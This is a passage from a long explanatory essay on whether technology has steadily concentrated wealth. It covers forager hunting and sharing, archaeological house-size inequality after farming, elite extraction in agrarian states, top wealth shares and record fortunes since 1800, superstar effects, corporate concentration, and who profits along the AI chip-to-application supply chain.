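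According to the historical argument, a good hunter could out-hunt his neighbours but couldn't get rich. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) confirms the first half of this claim, using 23,747 records from 1,821 hunters at 40 sites around the world. In some communities, some adults were only half as skilled as others. The average hunter's skill peaked at 33, but it had already reached 89% of that peak by 18 and didn't fall below that level until after 56.

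Nobody can observe skill directly, so the researchers inferred it from what people brought home. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{harvest} = \text{skill}^{\eta} \times \text{labour}^{\beta} \times \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ covers help from companions, dogs and guns. The exponent $\eta$ sets how much skill matters. If it is 1, a hunter with half the skill gets half the meat for the same hours, and if it is 0.5, he gets about 71%.

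The hunters in these records are modern, not Stone Age. None of their communities lives by hunting alone, and about 60% of the records come from one people, the Aché of Paraguay.

Luck and effort also matter a great deal. *Wild meat hunting and use by sedentarised Baka Pygmies in southeastern Cameroon* covers 1,946 trips by 121 hunters. The average trip produced little more than one animal, but some produced nine and others none. The length of a trip explained only about 11% of the variation in the number of animals. The men who brought home the most meat were often just those who hunted the most, and total hours explained about 67% of the variation in total catch across hunters. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because a hunter with more recorded trips has more hours and more animals.

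### What sharing does to a good hunter's gains

Unpredictable catches give hunters a reason to share. In a hypothetical camp of six hunters, five each make a kill on one day in ten, and the sixth, who is twice as good, on one day in five. Alone, an ordinary hunter would go ten days without a kill about 35% of the time, and even the best hunter would about 11% of the time. If all six share, the chance that the camp gets nothing for ten days is less than one in a thousand.

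The best hunter gives up about 42% of his catch for this insurance, since he makes two of every seven kills but gets only a sixth of the meat. Being twice as good as the others raises his family's supply by only a sixth. Koster and colleagues note that earlier research on food sharing mostly overlooked this asymmetry. He may not lose much in practice, though, since one family can't finish a large animal before it spoils.

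A hunter may also gain status. *Can Persistence Hunting Signal Male Quality?* cites evidence that successful hunters have more prestige and more reproductive success, though it is unclear whether the food or the status accounts for that success. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* reports that foraging men tend to favour activities that raise their standing relative to other men. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men rarely succeed in killing large game, and plants make up most of the diet. A better spear would therefore have improved only a small and unreliable part of the food supply.

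Prestige is much harder to bequeath than a field, and the 2009 study of wealth in small-scale societies found that hunter-gatherers pass on little of their advantage. So the claim about hunters is largely right for people who move around and share large game, but less so for foragers in general. Some fishing and hunting settlements on the Northwest Coast of North America had Gini coefficients for house size of up to 0.38, and some fortified foraging sites in Siberia were even more unequal. Researchers expect more inequality among foragers where food is predictable and concentrated in a few places. A family that controls a good fishing spot can exclude others from it, much as a landholder can exclude others from a field.

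### Houses before and after farming

Those figures for the Northwest Coast come from the largest archaeological study of early inequality, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025). The study compiled measurements of 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites, covering more than 10,000 years. It used house size, including storage space, as a proxy for wealth, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each site with at least five houses in use at about the same time.

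Farming reached different regions thousands of years apart, so the researchers dated each site relative to when farming became common locally.

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini for house size |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

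Inequality barely changed when people started farming. Lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years later, somewhat earlier in Asia and later in Europe. This delay is strong evidence against the idea that storable grain quickly made the best farmers rich.

The rows do not follow the same societies through time, however. About two-thirds of the sites in the fourth row are in Britain, and half of those in the last row are in West Asia and Cyprus. Archaeologists also used the sites they had access to, so the sample is far from random.

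The pattern is clearer when the researchers separate sites by their place in a settlement hierarchy, in which villages may fall under a town and the town under a capital. In the smallest settlements, which belonged to no hierarchy, the typical Gini stayed slightly below 0.25 with or without farming. Nearly all of the increase after farming began was in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy, and it was largest in those at the top. Over the several thousand years between early farming and large empires, the Gini was about 0.10 higher in large settlements than in small ones.

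Kohler and colleagues suggest that small communities may have rejected conspicuous differences in wealth, or expected prosperous families to give much of it away. People who moved to a town left behind the neighbours who could enforce those customs. Early farmers may also have produced too little surplus for anyone to get rich. House sizes don't show whether a village stopped people from accumulating wealth or produced too little for them to accumulate any.

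Migration could also explain some of the rise in inequality within towns. If the richest and poorest families from ten villages moved to the same town, the town would become very unequal and the villages more equal, even if nobody's wealth changed. The researchers see signs of this in the middle of the settlement hierarchy, where inequality began to fall at about the same time as it rose at the top.

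### Why house size probably understates inequality

House sizes are less unequal than wealth, because a family with a hundred times as much land as its neighbours doesn't build a house a hundred times as big. Suppose house area grows with the square root of wealth, so that a family four times as rich has a house twice as big. Five households with wealth of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 then have a wealth Gini of 0.40 but a house-area Gini of 0.21.

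Ortman, Bogaard and Munson (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, conclude that house size is a reasonable proxy for income but gives only a minimum estimate of wealth inequality. A family can own fields and herds without having a bigger house. Archaeologists also have trouble identifying some storage spaces and the housing of enslaved people. Calculating a separate Gini coefficient for each site leaves out the gap between a rich town and the poor villages around it.

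House size can also exaggerate differences in wealth, because a family with more children needs more room. This probably matters most for foragers, who own few other things that take up space. If so, material inequality rose more steeply from foraging to early states than the table suggests. That would support the historical argument about the size of the increase, but it wouldn't by itself explain the thousand-year delay or why the smallest farming villages stayed so equal.

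One palace among hundreds of similar houses might also barely change the Gini.

### Tools that made people more equal

Kohler and colleagues tested several technologies in a statistical model that also accounted for settlement hierarchy, scarce land and region. Horse riding was associated with higher inequality, and iron smelting with lower inequality. The iron result doesn't fit the idea that better technology generally favours the best operator, since metal tools should then have widened the gaps between households.

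Iron was cheaper than bronze, so ordinary farmers could afford better tools. It also let rulers arm far more men, and rulers who needed large armies may have had to treat these men better. But in the first 1,500 years after farming became common, iron was associated with more inequality, perhaps because it was still rare. This fits the competition view fairly well, since a new tool helped its first owners and then became cheap enough for everyone else.

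The result could partly be an artefact of using house sizes to measure inequality. Kohler, Green and Ortman (2026), in *Kuznets at -7000*, point out that people who stored wealth as metal may not have needed large houses. Using a slightly larger sample, they again found that iron went with lower inequality. They also estimated living standards from average house size, and found that living standards and inequality both rose over the long run but were only loosely related. In Britain, for example, houses became larger and more equal between the Late Bronze Age and the Late Iron Age.

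Ortman and colleagues similarly found that growth in inequality was, on average, independent of growth in productivity. This finding is hard to reconcile with Altman's guess that technology has widened the gap between people since the beginning. His claim is about differences in what people can create, which house sizes don't measure, but he also expected those differences to show up as wealth.

### Scarce land

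Farming made a much larger difference where land was scarce. Bogaard and colleagues classified sites by whether labour or land limited production, using evidence such as crop remains, cattle bones, written records and the scale of terraces and irrigation. The average Gini was 0.239 at the 734 labour-limited sites and 0.394 at the 442 land-limited ones.

The land-limited sites were more unequal in every major region, including regions without ploughs. They averaged 0.49 in South America and 0.35 in Europe, while the other sites averaged 0.24 in both. Some regional comparisons are weak; only two of the African sites were land-limited, for example. The smaller set of sites with measurable storage space showed the same contrast.

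At labour-limited sites, the Gini stayed around 0.25 no matter how long people had been farming. So, as the inheritance view predicts, growing crops doesn't seem to be enough to make a society unequal.

Powerful people could create the conditions that made land valuable, so land did not always become scarce through population growth alone. In the Andes, for example, the Inka state took over farmland, built monumental terraces and forcibly moved workers to other regions. The correlation between scarce land and inequality therefore doesn't show which came first.

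Ploughing with animals may have made inequality last longer. In the Americas, where farmers had no plough animals, land-limited farming depended on many people to build and maintain terraces, canals and drained fields. This kind of farming was less persistent there than elsewhere, and inequality rose and then fell. In Africa, Asia and Europe taken together, inequality kept rising. In Bronze Age Mesopotamia and Mycenaean Greece, elite households lent oxen to sharecroppers, who did the ploughing and gave the owners part of the harvest.

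### Large states could be fairly equal

Exceptions include large cities that depended on scarce land but had fairly similar houses, such as Teotihuacan in Mexico, Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley and Athens. These cities are hard to reconcile with the idea that inequality automatically rises with the size of a society.

*Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025) tested that idea using the same collection of houses. It counted the levels in each political hierarchy, from one level, where all settlements had equal rank, to six in Roman England. The number of levels explained 16% of the variation in inequality across all sites, 22% among top-ranked settlements and 27% among sites with at least 50 measured houses. Population size was a similarly weak predictor.

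In societies with at least three levels, the most unequal sites were much more unequal than those in societies with fewer levels, but other sites remained fairly equal. Larger states gave their elites more opportunity to accumulate wealth, but what elites did with that opportunity varied greatly.

Part of the difference may come from how people shared power. Feinman and colleagues rated each government on a scale from collective to autocratic and added this rating to the number of political levels. The combined measure explained 42% of the variation among sites with at least 50 houses. Among 29 top-ranked settlements with collective governments and at least three levels, only two were more unequal than the trend for autocratic settlements would predict.

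That result may be somewhat circular. The experts who rated the governments considered architecture along with leadership and the political economy, so a huge palace could raise the Gini and also make them more likely to call the government autocratic. Also, only 80 of the 643 top-ranked settlements were rated autocratic.

Inequality doesn't always fall when a large state breaks up. It fell in England after Roman rule ended around 410, which fits the view that large states cause inequality. One possible reason is that labour rather than land limited farming in early Saxon England, which would have made inherited estates less valuable. In central Mexico, however, inequality rose at several scales after Teotihuacan declined around 600. Teotihuacan had a relatively collective government, so its fall may have removed institutions that had kept inequality down. Two cases can't establish either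 explanation.

### How much the elites of old states took

House sizes show how unequal people were but not how much of the surplus the elite kept. To study this, Milanovic and colleagues estimated incomes in 28 pre-industrial societies, mostly from social tables. The extraction ratio, which is actual inequality as a percentage of the maximum possible, averaged about 77% in these societies, compared with 44% in the modern countries covering roughly the same territories.

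| Society | Average income as a multiple of subsistence | Income Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 CE | 2.1 | 0.39 | 75% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 94% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 69% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 113% |
| England and Wales, 1801 | 6.7 | 0.52 | 61% |

The elites of many of these societies came fairly close to taking everything above subsistence. They usually took somewhat less, probably because people might rebel and policing them cost money.

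In England, inequality and the captured share moved in opposite directions between 1290 and 1688. The Gini rose from 0.37 to 0.45, while the extraction ratio fell from 69% to 57%. The country had become much richer, so the elite could get further ahead of everyone else while taking a smaller part of what was available. The ratio had risen again by 1801, so it didn't fall steadily as the economy grew.

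These percentages are imprecise. A ratio shouldn't stay above 100% for long, since people can't live below subsistence for years. Mughal India's 113% may reflect data errors or actual starvation. The ratios also depend heavily on the subsistence level chosen. Milanovic and colleagues assume $300 a year at 1990 prices, but they mention that another economic historian used $400. At $400, Rome's ratio would rise from 75% to about 107%.

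The oldest society in the sample is more than 3,000 years younger than the first Mesopotamian cities. The estimates therefore describe mature agrarian states and can't show what happened when states first appeared. There is also no comparable ratio for foragers, so it is unknown whether the captured share rose between hunting societies and landholding ones.

### Whether a ruler who taxes is an operator

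The extraction ratio also doesn't measure what the elite contributed. Suppose a valley harvests 100 tonnes of grain and its people need 80 to survive. A ruler arrives with soldiers and takes the other 20, the whole surplus, without adding to the harvest. In the next valley, where people also need 80 tonnes, the ruler has a canal built that raises the harvest from 100 tonnes to 150, and takes 70. The extraction ratio is 100% in both valleys, but 50 of the second ruler's 70 tonnes exist only because of the canal.

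The first ruler collects grain without running the farms, as William the Conqueror's followers did, so he isn't an operator in any useful sense. The second runs part of the productive system, but he takes more than his canal added. Real rulers were often somewhere in between. Some provided irrigation, defence or a way to settle disputes, but their subjects usually had little say over how much they had to give in return.

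The number of people who pay tax to a ruler measures his power over them, which is different from the number he serves. A defender of the leverage view could count governing as a productive skill and argue that grain and writing let the best ruler serve more people. That might be true of rulers who built canals, but the same argument would also count successful extortion as a productive skill.

A ruler's sources of income may also affect how much power he must share. Feinman and colleagues found the greatest inequality in regions with metals and herd animals, which rulers could accumulate without depending much on their subjects' work. They claim that metals and herds helped rulers concentrate wealth where institutions failed to prevent it, but not that these resources caused autocracy by themselves. Their argument resembles Rudolf's, that governments look after people partly because they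 need their labour. It also has the same weakness, because the regions differed in many other ways.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of the argument's step about landholders. Farming eventually made much larger fortunes possible, mainly where land was scarce and where settlements belonged to political hierarchies. But in the argument, hunters, factory masters and software founders gain by running something well, whereas many of the richest people in farming societies gained by owning land or taxing those who worked it. Archaeologists can't tell from a large house whether its owner got rich by farming well or by taking grain from others.

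## Whether factories and software raised the largest fortunes further

From about 1800 the evidence is much better, because courts and tax offices recorded what people left when they died. Historians can use these records, instead of house sizes, to estimate how much of a country's private wealth the richest 1% held.

### Top shares since 1800

If every new technology let the most successful people pull further ahead, the share of the richest 1% should have risen through the age of factories and gone on rising. It rose until about 1914, then fell for more than sixty years. These are rough figures from Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* and later research on estates and tax returns:

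| Share of private wealth held by the richest 1% | Around 1810 | Around 1910 | Low point, 1970s–80s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 55% | 70% | 20% |
| France | 45% | 60% | 20% |
| Sweden | 55% | 60% | 20% |
| United States | 25% | 45% | 25% |

The American figure for 1810 is based on very little evidence. In the three European countries, the richest 1% already held about half of all wealth before most factories were built, so industry can explain only part of the concentration in 1910.

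Factories do seem to account for the increase in wealth inequality in France. Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2006), in *Wealth Concentration in a Developing Economy*, used estate records from 1807 to 1994 and found that inequality grew until 1914 because industrial and financial fortunes grew so fast. But the very rich also got older over the fifty years before 1914, from typically being in their fifties to mostly being in their seventies and eighties. By then they lived off their investments and many no longer ran a business, as the inheritance view would predict.

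The top share of wealth has risen again since about 1980, mostly in the United States, though economists disagree about how much. Saez and Zucman (2016), in *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913*, estimated that the richest 0.1% increased their share of American wealth from 7% in 1978 to 22% in 2012. Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2023), in *Top Wealth in America*, estimated only 14% for 2016. The gap comes largely from the rates of return they assumed. Tax returns show the income from an asset but not its value, so researchers estimate the value by dividing the income by a rate of return. Someone who receives $1 million in interest has $100 million if the rate is 1%, but only $25 million if it is 4%. Rich people tend to earn higher rates than average, so applying the average rate to them overstates their wealth.

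The Federal Reserve's figures, which use a household survey instead, put the richest 1%'s share of American wealth at about 23% in 1989 and just under a third in late 2025. Catherine, Miller and Sarin (2025), in *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality*, find that top shares have hardly changed in three decades if one counts the value of future state pensions. Counting them is fair when comparing living standards, but it matters less for an argument about power, because nobody can sell a state pension or buy a newspaper with it.

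Britain and France have had much smaller increases than America, although people there use the same software. This difference is weaker evidence for the role of institutions than it seems, because the founders of most of the big software companies live in America and their wealth counts there.

### Why top shares fell

The fall between 1914 and about 1980 is the strongest evidence against a steady upward trend, because it happened during the decades of electrification, mass-produced cars, air travel and the first computers.

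One explanation is war. Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only mass-mobilisation wars and similar catastrophes have reduced inequality by much. Piketty also gives a large role to the shocks of 1914 to 1945, when bombing, inflation, nationalisation and defaults on foreign bonds wiped out many European fortunes. But destruction alone would have to be enormous to reduce the top share by much. Suppose the richest 1% hold 60 units of wealth and everyone else holds 40. If a war destroys half of what the rich own and nothing else, their share falls from 60% to 43%. To bring their share down to 20%, the war would have to destroy five-sixths of their wealth.

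Taxation could explain the rest of the decline, and Piketty thinks it stopped the old fortunes from recovering. The top rate of estate tax reached 77% in the United States and 80% in Britain. Even a lower rate can greatly reduce a family's share of the country's wealth if it applies at every death. Suppose total wealth grows by 2% a year, and a family reinvests everything, earns 3% a year after other taxes and pays half its wealth in estate tax every 30 years. The family's share is down by a third after one generation and by 55% after two.

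Waldenström (2024) argues more optimistically in *Richer and More Equal* that other people earned enough over the century to buy homes and build up pensions, so their wealth grew faster than that of the rich, who mostly didn't get poorer. If the 60 units of the richest 1% double and the other 40 grow tenfold, the top share falls to 23% although nobody loses anything.

Two neutral countries help to separate these explanations. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its top share fell about as far as those of Britain and France, so a drop that large didn't require a war. Switzerland also stayed out, but *Income and Wealth Concentration in Switzerland over the Twentieth Century* (Dell, Piketty and Saez, 2007) found a much smaller decline there. Sweden taxed large fortunes heavily and many Swedish families came to own their homes, whereas Switzerland taxed them lightly and most Swiss families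 rent. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of taxes from that of home ownership.

If taxes were the main reason the top share fell, a defender of the leverage view can say that governments held back an underlying trend toward concentration. But if Waldenström is right, there was no such trend, and the top share fell because technology raised ordinary families' earnings.

### The largest single fortunes

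The richest 1% of Americans includes over a million households, most of them worth far less than a billion dollars. The historical argument is about the few at the very top, whose fortunes fell even more steeply.

John Jacob Astor, who had invested heavily in New York land, left about $20 million by most accounts when he died in 1848. Rockefeller became the first billionaire on 29 September 1916, after a boom in Standard Oil shares, according to The Straits Times' *Who was the first billionaire?* (2026). In 1957 *Fortune* magazine listed the oilman J. Paul Getty as the richest American, with $700 million to $1 billion. When *Forbes* published its first list of 400 rich Americans in 1982, the shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig ranked highest, with $2 billion. Gates's fortune briefly passed $100 billion in 1999.

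| | Main source of wealth | Fortune | Ratio to American GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astor, 1848 | Furs and land | $20 million | Just under 1% |
| Rockefeller, 1916 | Oil | $1 billion | 1.5% to 2% |
| Getty, 1957 | Oil | $0.7–1 billion | 0.15% to 0.2% |
| Ludwig, 1982 | Shipping | $2 billion | 0.06% |
| Gates, 1999 | Software | $100 billion | 1% |
| Musk, December 2026 | Rockets and cars | $900 billion | 2.8% |

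Rockefeller's ratio is given as a range because *The Economist* puts his peak at about 1.5% of output, while $1 billion in 1916 was closer to 2% of output that year. All the older fortunes are approximate, since rich people often hid what they had. But Ludwig's ratio is about a twenty-fifth of Rockefeller's, and *Forbes* is unlikely to have overlooked enough wealth to explain the gap.

Between 1916 and 1982, the largest American fortune shrank in purchasing power as well as relative to the economy. Prices rose roughly ninefold over that period, so the richest American of 1982 could buy less than a quarter of what Rockefeller could in 1916.

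Technologies that reached more people also did not always produce larger fortunes, which counts against the argument. Software reaches more people than oil ever did, but the largest fortune from selling software was smaller, relative to the American economy, than the largest from refining oil. The person who eventually overtook Rockefeller by that measure did so mainly by making physical things.

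### The first trillion dollars

Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, when his rocket company SpaceX first sold shares to the public. Estimates varied by source and time of day. South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world's first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026) gives almost $1.05 trillion at the opening price of $150 a share. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What Elon Musk's trillion means in real terms*, gives $1.1 trillion at midday, and The Straits Times gives $1.2 trillion at the end of the day. These estimates equal between 3.2% and 3.7% of American GDP in 2026, using the International Monetary Fund's figure of $32.38 trillion.

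By 3 December he had just over $900 billion, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026). That was still more than the next three people on the list had together, and it gives the 2.8% in the table. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth in current dollars at an annual rate of 6.2%, or about 1.5% over a quarter, which would lower the ratio of his wealth to GDP by only 0.04 percentage points. Share prices affect the ratio far more. At his low point in August it was 2.1%, barely above the higher estimate for Rockefeller.

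The lead over Rockefeller is also very new. *Forbes* estimated Musk's fortune at $195 billion in 2024 and $342 billion in 2025, or about 0.7% and 1.1% of GDP. The lead appeared in about a year and comes almost entirely from the share prices of two companies, which is some reason to doubt that it reflects a ten-thousand-year trend.

### How much of it comes from AI

Most of the first trillion-dollar fortune probably didn't come from AI. The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO makes Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire* (2026) valued Musk's stake in SpaceX at roughly $866 billion, about four-fifths of his wealth at the time. Most of the rest is his stake in the carmaker Tesla.

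SpaceX contains an AI business because it merged with Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026. The merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI, which also owned the social network X, at $250 billion, so xAI made up a fifth of the combined value. If a fifth of Musk's SpaceX stake represents xAI, that part comes to about $170 billion, or a sixth of his fortune at the listing.

That estimate could easily be far off. Musk controlled both companies, so no outside buyer had to agree that xAI was worth $250 billion. Investors may also be paying for AI in his other businesses, such as Tesla's self-driving cars. The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026) describes how analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley recommended SpaceX in October as a cheap way to bet on both space and AI. People who bought the shares didn't have to say which of the two they wanted.

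buzb.uz's *Elon Musk Again the Richest Person in the World* (2026) ties a $497 billion rise in Musk's wealth to the merger with xAI. But $497 billion is the entire increase between the 2025 and 2026 *Forbes* lists, and The Standard's *Elon Musk tops new Forbes billionaires list with worth of US839b* attributes it to higher values for Tesla and SpaceX in general.

Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chip designer Nvidia, has a fortune that depends much more directly on AI. InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) put it at $133 billion at the start of December, which is 0.4% of American GDP. He was then the fourteenth-richest person in the world, down from the top ten a month earlier. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world's top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026) reported that he lost $15.1 billion on one day in November, when Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% after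 the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections made investors fear tighter rules on data centres. Investors evidently think that much of an AI fortune depends on what governments allow.

### Whether the money is real

McCormick's objection that Musk would crash the price if he tried to sell can be quantified. US News' *Musk tops $1 trillion net worth after record SpaceX debut* reports that the listing raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Buyers therefore paid for about 4% of SpaceX, and the price they paid set the value of the rest. Musk's stake was more than eleven times as large as the biggest share offering in history.

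A 46% discount would bring his December fortune down to Rockefeller's 1.5%, but a fair comparison would treat both fortunes the same way. Rockefeller's billion was also a share price multiplied by a number of shares, and he couldn't have sold all of Standard Oil in a week either.

Musk also has little reason to sell. A large shareholder can borrow against shares to buy other things and still keep the votes. For someone interested in power, it doesn't matter that he can't easily turn the shares into cash. The shares' quoted value is a poor guide to what he could spend, but a somewhat better one to the size of what he controls.

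### Ranking the tycoons

The Economist tried to measure that control in a ranking from spring 2026. For each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet, its journalists chose the five people who did most to control, distribute and popularise the technology. They adjusted each company's peak figures for the size of the economy or population at the time. Their score for how firmly each tycoon controlled the company was subjective.

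Ford ranked first because of his company's size and his control of it, as well as his wealth. He was worth well over 1% of GDP. His company employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925, and more than 40% of the cars on American roads in 1917 were Model Ts. After 1919, his family owned the whole company. Bezos ranked fourth. Musk ranked eighth, mostly because of cars and rockets, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta ranked eleventh because of social media. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, were in the bottom half.

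Ford also came first in surveys of 50 business historians from 2001, 2011 and 2021 (Fortune, 2024). The historians were judging greatness as entrepreneurs rather than power, so the surveys are only a loose check on The Economist's ranking. That ranking would probably look different today, because Musk's wealth and SpaceX's market value have both risen since.

A bigger problem with using the ranking to predict the effects of AI is that it treats employees as a source of power. That made sense for Ford, whose workers depended on him for their livelihoods. But the heads of AI companies scored badly partly because their companies need so few workers, and 80,000 Hours argues that not needing workers is what would make an AI owner dangerous. Someone who ran a third of the economy with robots would get no points for employment. The low scores show that AI tycoons don't yet resemble Ford, but they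 could still be dangerous.

### What television did to entertainers

We cannot tell from these fortunes whether wider reach had any effect, because too much else changed at the same time. Testing this would require giving a new technology to some places and not others, more or less at random.

*Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) uses the rollout of American television to test Rosen's theory that top performers gain most when they can reach a bigger audience. Early stations had to film near their antennas, mostly live, so each new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience than a theatre of a few hundred seats. The government rolled out stations according to a priority list based on factors such as population. In 1948 it discovered that signals from neighbouring stations interfered with each other and stopped issuing licences for four years, which left places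 that had been next in line without stations.

Koenig compared 722 local labour markets between 1940 and 1970, using census data on actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers.

- Before television, about 4% of entertainers earned enough to be in the top 1% of all American earners. A local station added another 4 percentage points, so it doubled their number.
- Just below that, between the 95th and 99th percentiles, the increase was about half as large, and could have been zero.
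- Entertainers in the middle lost out. Fewer of them had jobs that paid between the 25th and 90th percentiles, and more had badly paid ones.
- Where people could receive a television signal, the number of entertainers fell by about 13%. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to over a fifth.

None of this happened in places where the freeze had blocked a station. It also didn't happen to doctors, engineers and managers in the places that got one, so a general local boom can't explain it. Entertainers moving to television towns could explain at most a quarter of the effect.

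Then the videotape recorder arrived in 1956. Stations no longer needed to film locally, because a show recorded in one place could be broadcast everywhere, and by 1970 the local advantage had disappeared. Koenig describes Korla Pandit, an organist in Los Angeles who performed in a jewelled turban and pretended to be Indian. Local television had made him a favourite, but once videotape brought in shows from elsewhere, he failed to become a national star and reportedly ended up teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

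Koenig's study is the best available evidence for the leverage view's mechanism, but it is fairly narrow. The census recorded very high wages only as above a certain limit, so Koenig can't say whether the biggest stars earned twice or fifty times as much as the smaller ones. He measured pay, which leaves out station owners' profits and what viewers gained from free shows. He also told the American Economic Association that superstar effects arise only in special circumstances, where two mediocre people can't replace one very good one.

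### Superstar firms

Most modern fortunes come from owning a company, so it also matters whether wider reach favours a few companies, as it did a few entertainers.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examined census records of American businesses in six broad sectors from 1982 to 2012. It measured the four largest firms' share of sales in each narrowly defined industry. The average share rose in every sector, from about 15% to about 30% in retail and from about 38% to 43% in manufacturing. Concentration increased most in industries where productivity grew fastest and firms took out more patents, which suggests that the leaders won customers by being better than their competitors, at least at first.

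Critics say that the American census measures concentration in the wrong market. It leaves out imports, and Amiti and Heise (2021), in *U.S. Market Concentration and Import Competition*, found that concentration in manufacturing was roughly flat once they included foreign firms' sales. Many services are local, so national concentration can rise even as customers gain more choice. Suppose ten towns each have one bookshop, with 10% of the national market and 100% of its own town's. A chain then opens in all ten towns and takes half the customers. The largest firm's share of the national market has risen from 10% to 50%, but every reader can now choose between two shops. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, similarly found that local concentration fell while national concentration rose.

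In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) went back much further, using tax statistics that cover all American corporations. They found that the largest 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in recent years. The share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration grew mainly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and mainly in services and trade afterwards. It grew most in industries that invested heavily in research and computers.

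The number of corporations grew from roughly half a million around 1930 to about six million. When millions of tiny firms incorporate, the largest 1% includes far more companies, so its share of assets rises even if no big firm has grown. A rough correction is to compare similar numbers of companies. The largest 1% of half a million is 5,000 companies, and the largest 0.1% of six million is 6,000. The share of assets held by about this many companies rose from 70% to 88%, so concentration still increased, but by a good deal less than the figures for the largest 1% suggest.

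### Big companies without big owners

The gradual rise in corporate concentration is strange given the history of personal wealth. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, American business became more concentrated while American wealth became less so, and the largest fortunes became very small by Rockefeller's standards. Wider reach and economies of scale produced giant companies throughout this period without producing huge personal fortunes.

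The reason is that a founder's fortune is the value of the company multiplied by the fraction of it that the founder holds. Ford and his family held all of his company. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors and is also in The Economist's top ten, held a very small part of his, and many other people held the rest. By the SpaceX listing, Musk held about half of a company worth $1.75 trillion. If he had held a tenth, his stake would have been worth $175 billion, or 0.5% of GDP, well below Rockefeller's ratio.

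Technology strongly affects the first number. The second depends on how much money a founder has to raise from others, on inheritance and taxes, and on whether pension funds and small savers buy shares. Graham is probably right that founders keep more of their companies because starting one has become cheaper. But this advantage comes from their bargaining position with investors, which could reverse. AI companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres, which is one reason Amodei holds so little of Anthropic.

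In America, the largest fortunes and the top shares moved roughly together. Both rose until the First World War, fell until about 1980 and have risen since. The captured share is harder to follow because nobody has a long series for it. Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over half a century, so it doesn't show whether the share changed. *The Rise of Market Power* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that American firms charged on average 21% more than the cost of producing one more unit in 1980 and 61% more in 2016, which would be consistent with owners keeping more of what their companies create.

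Other economists doubt that the increase was this large, and a larger markup over the cost of making one more unit doesn't necessarily mean larger profits. When fixed costs grow, firms need a bigger margin on each sale just to break even. A program that costs $1 billion to write and nothing to copy has an infinite percentage markup, but its maker can still go bankrupt if sales don't cover the $1 billion.

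Musk's fortune is an even less reliable guide to the fraction of value that owners capture, because share prices mostly reflect the profits investors expect in the future. His fortune nearly halved in the summer of 2026, and he lost more than anyone else on Bloomberg's list of the 500 richest people had ever owned. But SpaceX was launching the same rockets for much the same customers at the end of July as in June, so the fraction of the value it created that went to its owners can't have halved in six weeks.

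## Whether AI companies can keep the value their systems create

A business that uses AI pays the company that made the application or the model, which spends much of that money renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company buys its chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which pays a factory in Taiwan to make them. A company anywhere along this chain can keep a large share of the surplus only if its customers have no better alternative.

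### From chips to applications

By late 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026). Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres. Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, no matter who designed them. It depends in turn on printing machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and on memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

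| Layer | Main suppliers | Latest share | Profit as a part of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips | TSMC: over 40% (2025) |
| Designing chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia: over 66% of capacity in use | Nvidia: over half (year to January 2026) |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Together 71% of AI capacity | Amazon's cloud business: 39% (third quarter of 2026) |
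| Models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and the makers of downloadable models | OpenAI: 28% of the capacity that the five named companies' laboratories use | Anthropic: a loss of 3% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Applications | Thousands of firms, including the model companies | No reliable figure | Few publish accounts |

The profit column gives net profit for the chip companies and operating profit for the others, so the comparison is rough. Profits are highest where suppliers are few, although TSMC keeps less of its revenue as profit than Nvidia does, despite having hardly any competition.

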